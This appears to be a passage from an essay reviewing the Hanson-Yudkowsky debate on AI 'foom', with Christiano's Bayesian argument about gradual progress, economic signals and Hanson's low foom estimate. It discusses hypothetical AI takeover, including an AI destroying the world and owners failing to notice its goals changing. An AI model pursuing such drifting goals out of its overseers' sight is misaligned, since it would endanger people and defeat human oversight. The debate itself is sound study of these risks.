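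Paul Christiano complained in *paulfchristiano's Shortform* that believers in a fast takeoff don't accept that steady progress counts against their view. Their view allows almost anything until right at the end, he wrote, whereas the gradual view implies the steady progress that people have seen. He compared it to two people guessing when the world will end. Alice says it will happen at time 1, and Bob says it is equally likely to happen at any time between 0 and 1. Each moment the world survives counts slightly against Bob. If an observer begins with even odds, then by time 0.9 she should favor Alice by ten to one, because Bob gave only a 10% chance that the world would last that long.

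The years since 2008 are therefore some evidence against a sudden foom, but weaker evidence than in Christiano's example. Yudkowsky tied the jump to a threshold and never said it was equally probable at every moment. Machines that have not reached that threshold can't show what happens beyond it.

Economic statistics may not settle the matter in time either. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expected the world's output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He thought AI would be driving cars and earning money long before it was superintelligent. Yudkowsky doubted this, partly because regulation slows the use of new products. He thought the economy might give no warning, and seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

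In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to arguments of this kind. They have an interest in the outcome, since they published the essay through Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They complain that they can find no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites their critics, much as Hanson complained in November 2008. But "unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for Yudkowsky's position in the debate, because he had named outcomes that would count against him, including an AI that its programmers push smoothly past the human level. Developments so far resemble the early part of that outcome, but the decisive part is what happens once the research no longer needs people.

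Yudkowsky later kept the threshold but made it less exact. In September 2021 he wrote that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly go foom, and that he was less sure the further an AI was below that level. He treated rapid gains from simply training larger systems as a separate matter, which might or might not carry an AI past the threshold. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, a report on one of his recent debates, describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who changed his mind radically. His 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

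Hanson has hardly moved on the main question. In a 2023 essay he put the chance of a foom at "much less than one percent". He argued that a foom needs a jump in technology that is unusually large, improves a very wide range of abilities, and stays secret within one project for a long time. Each is rare, and he thought all three together were much rarer. He also doubted that the owners of a valuable AI would fail to notice its goals changing.

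Hanson's low figure applies only to a foom, not to every way AI might replace people. Commenters on 1a3orn's review pointed out that Hanson expects artificial minds to eventually replace humanity and is fairly content with that, though many others would call it a catastrophe. The two men therefore no longer disagree only about the timing and locality of a foom. Even if growth turns out to be as gradual and widely shared as Hanson predicted, Yudkowsky could still regard the result as the disaster he had warned about.
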